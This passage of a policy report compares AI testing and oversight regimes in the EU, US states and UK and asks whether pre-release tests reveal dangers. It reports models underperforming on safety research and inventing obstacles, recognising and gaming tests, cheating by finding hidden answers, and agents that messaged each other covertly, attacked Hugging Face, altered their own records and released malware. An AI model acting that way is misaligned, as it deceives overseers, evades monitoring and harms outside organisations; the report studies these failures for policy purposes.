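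On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent auditor or evaluator check it again, and make a board committee responsible for the whole process.

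The accord mainly concerns a company's controls. An auditor could confirm that Heron's developer runs its chosen biology tests without testing whether Heron itself can help someone make a pathogen. The signatories agreed to work out common standards later, and there is no shared auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The accord has no legal force, though the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

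Two months later, after a meeting on 3 December, the companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement. Anthropic already had METR in its offices, but the December deadline suggests that some of the other companies had not yet hired an auditor.

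The administration has been firmer about incident reporting. In October, its new Super Intelligence Force told developers that reporting security incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. Yet UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how officials would monitor reporting or what would happen to a company that did not report. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the force has until 1 February 2027 to give Trump its recommendations, and its head, Jay Clayton, has called incident reporting a central priority.

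### How much outside testing differs between companies

The indicator that the Future of Life Institute compiled in November 2025 covers one model from each of eight developers.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Deepest access reported | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | About a week for UK AISI | Early versions of the model | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
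| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including UK AISI, CAISI and METR | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only or base model | OpenAI for work done before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Three to five weeks | Safety filters off | Google, whose staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base model | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
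| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government academy | Not stated | Helpful-only or base model | Testers, once the model is out |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | – | – | – |

xAI gave its testers five times as long as Anthropic did, and deeper access. But it didn't name them, so nobody can ask them what they found or how hard they looked. Readers can learn more from a short test by a named institute that publishes its results than from a long one by unnamed testers. Google DeepMind's testers were also anonymous. The company paid them, and its own experts decided how serious their findings were.

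OpenAI's outside tests had a different weakness, because they finished only after many of its staff were already using the model.

The indicator is now a year old, and some of the gaps have narrowed. Google DeepMind and xAI have agreements with CAISI, METR works inside Anthropic, and Meta has promised to bring in an auditor. These changes were all voluntary, which supports the voluntary approach. Still, three of the eight companies mentioned no outside testing two years after the British government founded its institute, and no public body outside the EU could have required it.

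Safety documents have sometimes been late as well. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety report until weeks later, TechCrunch reported. Google said the launch was experimental, but the public was already using the model.

### Holding back a model, and taking back a promise

Testing protects people only if the company acts on a bad result. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do. No official had ordered OpenAI to shelve it, and the company gave up whatever it would have earned from its best new product.

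Opponents of a legal duty can fairly cite this decision, but it is an imperfect example of what companies do without a law, because OpenAI had signed the EU's Code and was still answering for its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. A company under less scrutiny might have released the same model. Without the leak to a newspaper or an announcement, outsiders would not have known that OpenAI was deciding whether to release it.

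Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter rules and pointed to their companies' recent pauses in testing and releasing models. The executives don't present these pauses as a reason to leave such decisions to them. They may be worried about the technology, about rivals that don't pause, or both.

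In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which the company commits itself to safety measures. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI had likewise reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change.

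Anthropic's reasoning is the same as in the payoff table for Heron's developer and its rival. The revised policy also added regular risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine. Anthropic later delayed training its next model, which showed that it was still willing to do some of what it no longer promised. But a government that relies on such voluntary action has to trust the judgement of whoever runs the company at the time, under whatever competitive pressure they face.

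### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three American states have passed laws that make companies publish their safety policies. They leave the choice of tests to the company.

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Under the bill's text, a developer must also follow its own framework. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law therefore requires Heron's developer to run a biology test only if its framework promises one.

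New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with Heron's €20 billion annual turnover takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, while its maximum fine in the EU would be €600 million.

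New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help a new state office review companies' frameworks. The centre could become a useful source of public test results. The Paypers mentions no power to demand unreleased models, so the centre may have to rely on companies' cooperation, as UK AISI does.

Illinois has gone furthest. Its Senate Bill 315 contains similar requirements from the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028, the lawyer Tam explains in *United States*. The audits check compliance, so an auditor would notice if Heron's developer had skipped a test it promised, but wouldn't necessarily repeat the test or assess whether it was any good.

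None of the three states prescribes a particular test before release, and none is reported to have the power to keep a model off the market. California comes closest to a duty to test, because it makes a company's own promises legally binding. This improves on a purely voluntary policy, but it gives developers a reason to be vague, since it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate evaluations" than a promise to run ten named ones. In Congress, members of both parties have proposed bills that would require evaluations before release and create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but Tam notes that none has become law.

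### How the systems compare

| System | Who tests | When | Access for outsiders | Who sees the results | After a refusal or a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code | The company, plus outside evaluators for most signatories' new models | Mainly before release | "Appropriate" to the risk, under the Code | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; the Commission can test, restrict or withdraw a model |
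| US: CAISI agreements | CAISI and other agencies | Before and after release | Often a version with fewer safeguards | The company and the government | No legal penalty; the company decides |
| US: executive order | The NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Agreed under confidentiality rules | The government, which may share them with developers | No licensing power |
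| US: White House accord | The company; an auditor checks its controls | During training and use | Agreed with the auditor | The company's board committee | No legal penalty |
| California | The company, under its own framework | As its framework provides; summary due by release | None required | The public, in summary | Fines for breaking the law or the framework |
| New York | The company; the Binghamton centre will do its own evaluations | As its framework provides | None reported | The public, through reports on each model | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
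| Illinois | The company; an auditor checks compliance | Audits yearly from 2028 | Access for the audit | The auditor, and the public through reports | No blocking power reported |
| UK | UK AISI | Before and after release | Agreed with each company | The company and the government; UK AISI publishes some | No legal penalty; the company decides |

Some of these differences matter less than they appear to, because the five developers that work with CAISI have all signed at least the safety chapter of the EU's Code. They have little reason to run worse biological tests for California than for Europe, so Americans and Britons probably benefit from any extra testing the EU requires.

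The difference is much larger for Meta, which rejected the Code and had no CAISI agreement in May. In the United States, Meta has joined the accord and must publish its policies under the state laws, but it may choose its own tests. In the EU, it must be able to show that its evaluations reflect the state of the art, as must a Chinese developer that wants European customers.

Governments also differ in what they can do when a company refuses access to a model. UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, and its director could only report this to Parliament, whereas the Commission can demand access and fine a company that withholds it. When companies cooperate, however, British and American specialists can test the model itself before its release, while the AI Office might receive only a written report, and only on the day the model goes on sale.

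The table is least reliable as a guide to practice when a model gets a bad test result. The executive order gives officials no power to license models, and CAISI's agreements leave the release decision with the company. But earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Officials can therefore still stop a release in a country without a testing law, and the company has less warning of what they will object to than it would under such a law.

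## Whether tests before release reveal the dangers

Tests can prove a danger much more easily than they can rule one out. If evaluators get a model to break into a well-defended practice network, they know it can do so. If they fail after three weeks of trying, the model may be unable to do it, or they may not have found the way to make it succeed. The more often a test misses dangerous models, the less people should trust a model that passes it.

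### What a pass is worth

In a hypothetical example, companies test 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. The test catches 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous models | 60 | 40 |
| 900 safe models | 45 | 855 |

Of the 895 models that pass, 40 are dangerous:

40 ÷ 895 ≈ 4.5%

Before the test, each model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, so a pass cuts the risk by a little more than half. If the test catches only 20% of the dangerous models, 80 of them pass along with the same 855 safe ones:

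80 ÷ 935 ≈ 8.6%

A pass on this weaker test is hardly worth having, yet the developer could report it in the same words.

A bad result is more informative than a good one. With the better test, 60 of the 105 flagged models are dangerous, or 57%. With the weaker test, 20 of the 65 flagged models are dangerous, or 31%, which is still three times the risk before testing. Even a poor test can therefore justify holding a model back for a closer look, although it does little to justify a release.

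Nobody knows the real numbers, and they will change. If models become more capable and 30% of them are dangerous, a model that passes the better test will still have a 15% chance of being dangerous. Research from 2025 and 2026 also suggests several reasons tests may catch fewer dangers than their designers intend.

### Testers may not see the model at its best

Charnock and colleagues argue that outside testers' limited time and access lead to false negatives, where a dangerous ability exists and the testers miss it. Limits on how often they can query a commercial model may also leave them with too few attempts for a reliable result. Say that Heron can break into a certain network in 5% of its attempts. A tester who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success at all:

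0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

A criminal gang could try a thousand times to get dangerous help from a model. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting testers read the model's reasoning, which helps them tell whether it is refusing a task or cannot do it. Their argument is plausible, but they surveyed existing practice and research and did not measure how many dangers testers miss.

GPT-6 Astra provides some direct evidence. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it added needless steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. According to OpenAI's report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as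 safety research and about 16% otherwise. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

One of the researchers said they had no evidence that Astra was doing this strategically, and thought it might find the tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them outright. Whatever the cause, a tester who used only the safety description would have measured less than two thirds of what Astra could do. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, and in most sessions the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly. Tests for dangerous abilities also tend to look suspicious, so they could easily underestimate a model in the same way.

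Testers therefore can't be sure they have met the Code's standard of matching likely misusers, especially because they don't know what methods someone will devise next year.

### The same model can score differently in another set-up

Most published safety scores come from testing a model on its own, one question at a time. Customers increasingly use models inside scaffolding, which is software that breaks up a job, calls tools and passes work between several copies of the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much scaffolding changes the scores.

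He tested six leading models on four sets of questions, on social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffolding, giving 60,112 scored answers. He had publicly registered his plan in advance, which made it harder to pick the most striking results afterwards.

Two of the three scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts for several workers and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. When it split a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the workers answered a different kind of question from the one the tester had written.

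Gringras therefore compared the formats directly in a separate experiment. Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions changed most safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. On sycophancy, models scored 19.6 points better when the questions were open-ended. He used an AI judge to mark the open-ended answers and a simpler method for the multiple-choice ones, so the gap reflects both the question format and the marking method. It does not mean that the models became safer.

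The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the scaffold that splits up tasks made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. A regulator could not correct for the scaffold's effect by subtracting a standard amount from every score. Gringras concludes that testers need to examine each configuration separately and that nobody should base a release decision on one combined safety score.

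His questions concern bias and flattery, not weapons or cyberattacks, so his figures can't show how much the results of a biological test would shift. He also built much of the experiment's software with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, and he asks for an independent team to repeat the experiment.

OpenAI has tested for a more dangerous behaviour, in which a model attacks computer systems outside its task. It built the test after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that such attacks could happen over 100 times less often when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That is good news for ChatGPT users, but a test in that set-up would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in the company's own laboratory, where the attack on Hugging Face started.

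Tests before release can also miss dangers that emerge over long conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that tests with a single prompt may miss how models behave in real use. A user can start with an innocent question and gradually change the subject, so a model that refuses a direct request may give the same help later in the conversation.

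### Some models recognise a test

A model that recognises a test could distort the result, just as a driver who slows down for a speed camera is recorded at a speed that isn't typical. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have shown that frontier models can reliably distinguish tests from real use, according to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy institute's summary of the research. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post from Apollo and OpenAI, says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests that judge a model's alignment by its behaviour. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American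 level within a few months.

One fear about testing before release is that models will behave better when they know they are being tested, and a small experiment in November 2026 found a model that did. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without the sentence and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used an obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative.

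A larger study by OpenAI's researchers found the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

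The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the genuine warning for a trick. To check this, Hsu and Arnesen told models that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference. Telling them the right purpose or a wrong one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

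This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, though the researchers could match test cases with real ones only approximately. Test recognition can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so evaluators can't correct for it by assuming that every score overstates safety.

Testers also can't easily measure how often models recognize that they are being tested. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade news site Forkast. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have recognized just as many and mentioned them less often. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports, citing the system card for OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra, that the model showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

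More realistic tests would help, but they may not stay realistic for long. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The company has begun building tests from real conversations with the names removed, yet a model can still notice if a simulated tool gives an inconsistent answer.

### Some tests are too easy, or break

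METR measures how long a task a model can complete. It tests the model on more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is called the 50% time horizon.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. For example, it found the hidden answers to some tasks instead of doing the work. METR got three very different results depending on how it counted the cheating.

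| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The middle figure has an upper limit of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which METR most needed to judge a strong model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

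METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This judgement is reasonable, but it depended partly on scores that OpenAI supplied.

Tests can also be too hard to measure a model's abilities. OpenAI's hacking test ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. METR later found that some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. If Heron fails an impossible task, its developer learns nothing about Heron's abilities, but may learn what Heron does when it can't succeed honestly.

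### How large a safety margin should be

The usual answer to an uncertain test is a safety margin, as in the Code. In the example with 1,000 models, suppose a margin raises the share of dangerous models that the test catches from 60% to 90%, but also raises the share of safe models it flags from 5% to 25%. Now 10 dangerous models and 675 safe ones pass:

10 ÷ 685 ≈ 1.5%

A model that passes with the margin is a third as likely to be dangerous as one that passes without it. The margin also means flagging 180 more safe models to catch 30 more dangerous ones. That would probably be worthwhile for a company that plans to publish its model's weights. A smaller margin might be enough for a minor update that runs only on the company's own servers.

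A margin works when dangerous models score just below the danger level, but it does much less when a model scores near zero because the testers asked in the wrong way or the test didn't cover the danger. GPT-5.6 Sol's results were too far apart for any sensible margin to cover. If a company had set its danger level at 40 hours, METR's usual method would have put the model well below it and the other two methods well above. The company would need a better test before it could choose a margin.

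A second test can help more than a wider margin if it fails for different reasons. If another test also misses 40% of dangerous models, independently of the first, only 16 of the 100 will pass both, and the risk after two passes falls to 1.9%. But if the models can detect both tests, the second may catch none of the 40 that the first missed. A company should therefore combine different kinds of evidence, such as a scripted test, open-ended attempts to make the model misbehave, and records of how its own staff use the model.

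Companies can also estimate how much their tests miss by running them on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw. If a test catches 12 out of 20 such models, the company has some basis for assuming a 60% catch rate, though a danger that arises on its own may be harder to find. Without such an estimate, a margin of 10 or 20 points is mostly guesswork.

### The test incidents of 2026

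In 2026 four companies disclosed that their models had reached other organisations' computers during tests.

| Company | Models | When it happened | When the company found out | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Unauthorised activity from May; attack on Hugging Face on 11–13 July | 19–20 July, though one team saw signs in late May | 21 July |
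| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal test model | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Meta | Reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | No date given | No date given | 5 August |
| Google | Gemini | May | July | 18 September |

The OpenAI case was the most serious. In May, during training, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages in a shared software service, and they found ways to access the internet. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. When the activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not realize that the agents had been communicating. They repaired the service, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

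METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the scoring program pass them anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents were guarding against a check that OpenAI's version of the program didn't perform.

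Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, while others refused. The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. This is a problem for any regulator that relies on a company's test records. The inquiry was also limited, because there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

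Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. Its tester, the security company Irregular, had left some test machines connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told Claude that they were not. Claude mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six such runs among 141,006, affecting three organisations.

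The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but kept going. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation and published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. The newest model stopped once it realised the target was real. Anthropic calls this pattern encouraging but warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison. The cases also show that a model that wrongly believes it is in a test may do things it would otherwise consider wrong.

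Irregular was also the tester in Meta's case. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that the model had been released in July. In Google's case, Irregular had asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company, but the model reached three real ones instead, partly by guessing login details. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google says Gemini stopped by itself each time and does not regard this as misalignment.

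Hiring an outside tester did not prevent these accidents. When several developers depend on the same specialist firm, a mistake in its set-up can affect all of them.

### Whether a duty tied to release would have helped

A duty to test before release would have done little about the main cause of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove it. The trouble also began during training, two months before the attack, so even if the company had planned to release the model, a full assessment shortly before launch could have come too late.

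The testing also created much of the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that protect their public products for these capability tests. A law that requires more such tests without rules for containing them could lead to more accidents. In an August 2026 letter about the Meta incident, the office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure rules that would apply to evaluations themselves. The containment and disclosure rules would be useful additions to any testing duty.

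Outside evaluators with ordinary access could not have seen the problem either. METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day that agents gained administrator access to the shared software service, according to OpenAI's timeline. METR had tested the model through a remote connection and received some information about internal incidents. It found it reassuring that OpenAI had been able to detect the model's cheating and concealment. But it warned that checking whether models were learning to evade monitoring would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide.

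A release duty could have helped more with the other incidents if it had required companies to check their test records carefully before signing off a model, which would have given Anthropic a reason to look sooner. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April, and the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

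The duty to reduce risks from a model's development fits the Hugging Face case best of the EU duties that can apply before release. A security rule designed to stop thieves doesn't clearly require a company to contain its own model. The Code's lighter tests during training might have helped, but companies choose what triggers them, and scheduled tests could easily miss agents that misbehave between tests.

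Continuous monitoring would have been more useful. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had studied the incident and knew what to look for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had already missed or failed to act on several warnings, so another alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the agents.

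It is less certain whether the duties covered OpenAI's research model, because lawyers disagree about models that a company uses only internally. The duties would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol once it was on sale in the EU. It was released publicly on 9 July, and its agents repeated part of the attack and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public collection. But the Commission could not have imposed a fine in July, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

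Google's case shows more clearly the purpose of the duty to report serious incidents, which may also apply before release. Irregular told Google about the incidents at the end of July, but Google confirmed them publicly only in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the few leading developers without a disclosed security lapse. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, the company thought it did not have to disclose the incidents because Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model. The EU rules would have required Google to tell the authorities, but not the public, and only if the incidents counted as serious. But when a company decides alone which failures matter, officials may not notice that several developers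 have had the same accident.

### What imperfect tests have changed

Tests before release can find some dangers even if they miss many. When OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, it found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. It adjusted which risky requests the models would refuse, but thezvi notes that this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests. Without those tests, the company might have learned about these problems only after release, from customers or criminals.

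Even a distorted test can rank models correctly. OpenAI reports that in the comparison of warnings in tests and real use, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in practice. The scores were useful for predicting which model would misbehave more, even though they predicted poorly how often it would do so. A regulator could use such a test to notice that a new version is worse than the last one, but shouldn't rely on the score to declare either safe.

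OpenAI also uses a large amount of computing power to run AI agents that search for faults in other models. Infobae reports that these agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their work and inventing records. A fixed list of questions would probably have missed some of these faults, because nobody would have thought to ask about them.

Sceptics can reply that the companies did all this testing themselves, and that a legal duty might add only a reassuring certificate. False reassurance is a real danger. In the example with 1,000 models, a company that treated a pass on the weaker test as proof of safety could drop other precautions and end up taking more risk than if it had never tested. Developers should therefore not treat a pass as proof. If Heron passes its cyber tests, its developer should still monitor how people use it, release it gradually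 and be ready to restrict it.

### Paying for better methods

A legal duty could also improve the tests, because Article 55's state-of-the-art standard gives companies a reason to pay for better methods. Gringras recommends testing each configuration separately. With four configurations, the cost of the 20 agent tests in the earlier example would rise from about $440,000 to about $1.76 million, which a company in a hurry may not spend unless its rivals must do the same.

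Independent work can be expensive too. METR estimates that its investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company. METR took no other payment, but it could hardly have examined so much material without the credits. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted. A levy on frontier developers could pay for such investigations and for embedded evaluators.

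More money won't necessarily keep tests ahead of the models. Evaluators may spend a year making a test realistic, only for the next model to recognise it as a test within days. METR has warned that it could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, because the models may have learned to hide them. To tell a better model from one that hides its faults, evaluators would need to follow how the company trained it and see what the company's monitoring caught during training. A law that funds better tests would therefore have to give evaluators access to those records as well as to the finished model.

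## Whether the EU AI Office can check the companies' tests

Four months after its powers took effect, the AI Office had sent frontier developers several rounds of questions about their testing. By early December 2026 it had not announced any model evaluations, orders to change a model or fines. The law allows all three, so the dispute over whether the testing duty binds companies in practice is now about the Office's staff, its access to models and its willingness to act.

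### Who does the checking

Reports of the Office's size seem to conflict because they count different groups. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. Stan's figure of 36, given the same week, is for the evaluation unit. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said about 35 people worked on enforcement. Henna Virkkunen had earlier said that 40 people worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*. By any of these counts, the group that can examine a frontier model's tests has fewer than 50 people.

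The Commission has also proposed 38 extra posts for the Office as a whole, and this second figure of 38 has added to the confusion. An Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7 described the expansion as already under way, but Soares explains that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. They would bring the Office to about 183 people, though not all of the new staff would test models.

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, over two and a half times as many people as the Office's safety team. Even if every new post went to that team, it would have 76 people. UK AISI's staff can also concentrate on research and testing, while the Office's staff must read Model Reports and prepare cases that could go to court. UK AISI has £66 million a year, whereas the amended AI Act specifies no amount for the Office.

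But a shortage of staff doesn't explain why the Office has yet to announce a single evaluation. Suppose that evaluating Heron would take ten people 20 business days, or 200 days' work. If each member of the safety team works 220 days a year, the team has:

38 × 220 = 8,360 days

Five such evaluations would take 1,000 of those days, about 12% of the total, and forty would take nearly all of them. The Office could therefore check a few of the most worrying models itself but would have to rely on the companies' reports for the rest. Hiring people with the right skills may be harder than hiring enough people, because anyone who can get the most out of an AI agent in a hacking test could probably earn far more at one of the companies.

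The Office can call on outsiders for some of this expertise. In June the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve for two years, and most work at universities (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). No country may have more than three nationals on the panel. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose subjects include model testing, as its lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

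Advisers can tell officials that a test looks weak, but the Office also needs people who can run a better one. It has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and the European Commission says one part of the contract covers the safety and security of AI agents. Contractors could add skills quickly, but the best firms may also work for the developers. Irregular, for instance, was the tester in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so a regulator that hired it would be asking it to check its own customers.

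### How much access the Office can demand

An implementing regulation, which adds practical detail to the Act, came into force on 10 August 2026. It covers how the Commission evaluates models, chooses independent experts and runs proceedings that could end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under this regulation, the European Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can ask for all the access the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Where necessary, the Commission may also make the company switch off logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, Heron's developer could read the test questions in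 its logs and train the next model to answer them.

This goes at least as far as the deepest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. UK AISI and CAISI have to negotiate for each kind of access. But the Commission's request must still suit the purpose of the evaluation. To find out whether Heron can break into a network, testers would need a helpful-only version and good tools, but probably not a copy of the weights. Storing a copy in Brussels would also create a second place from which the weights could be stolen.

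### The first four months of enforcement

When OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission about their agents' break-ins in July, it could not yet compel them to say more. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on them by 26 August, so Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late for at least some of them.

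The safety inquiry probably reached fewer companies than the more than 30 recipients that Borak counts in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq describes two sets of requests and attaches that figure to the set about copyright and training data, which went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. The safety questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models, and the Commission has not said how many. Mätzler likewise says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Arab48 reported in October that officials were reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, but probably not all of those replies covered safety tests.

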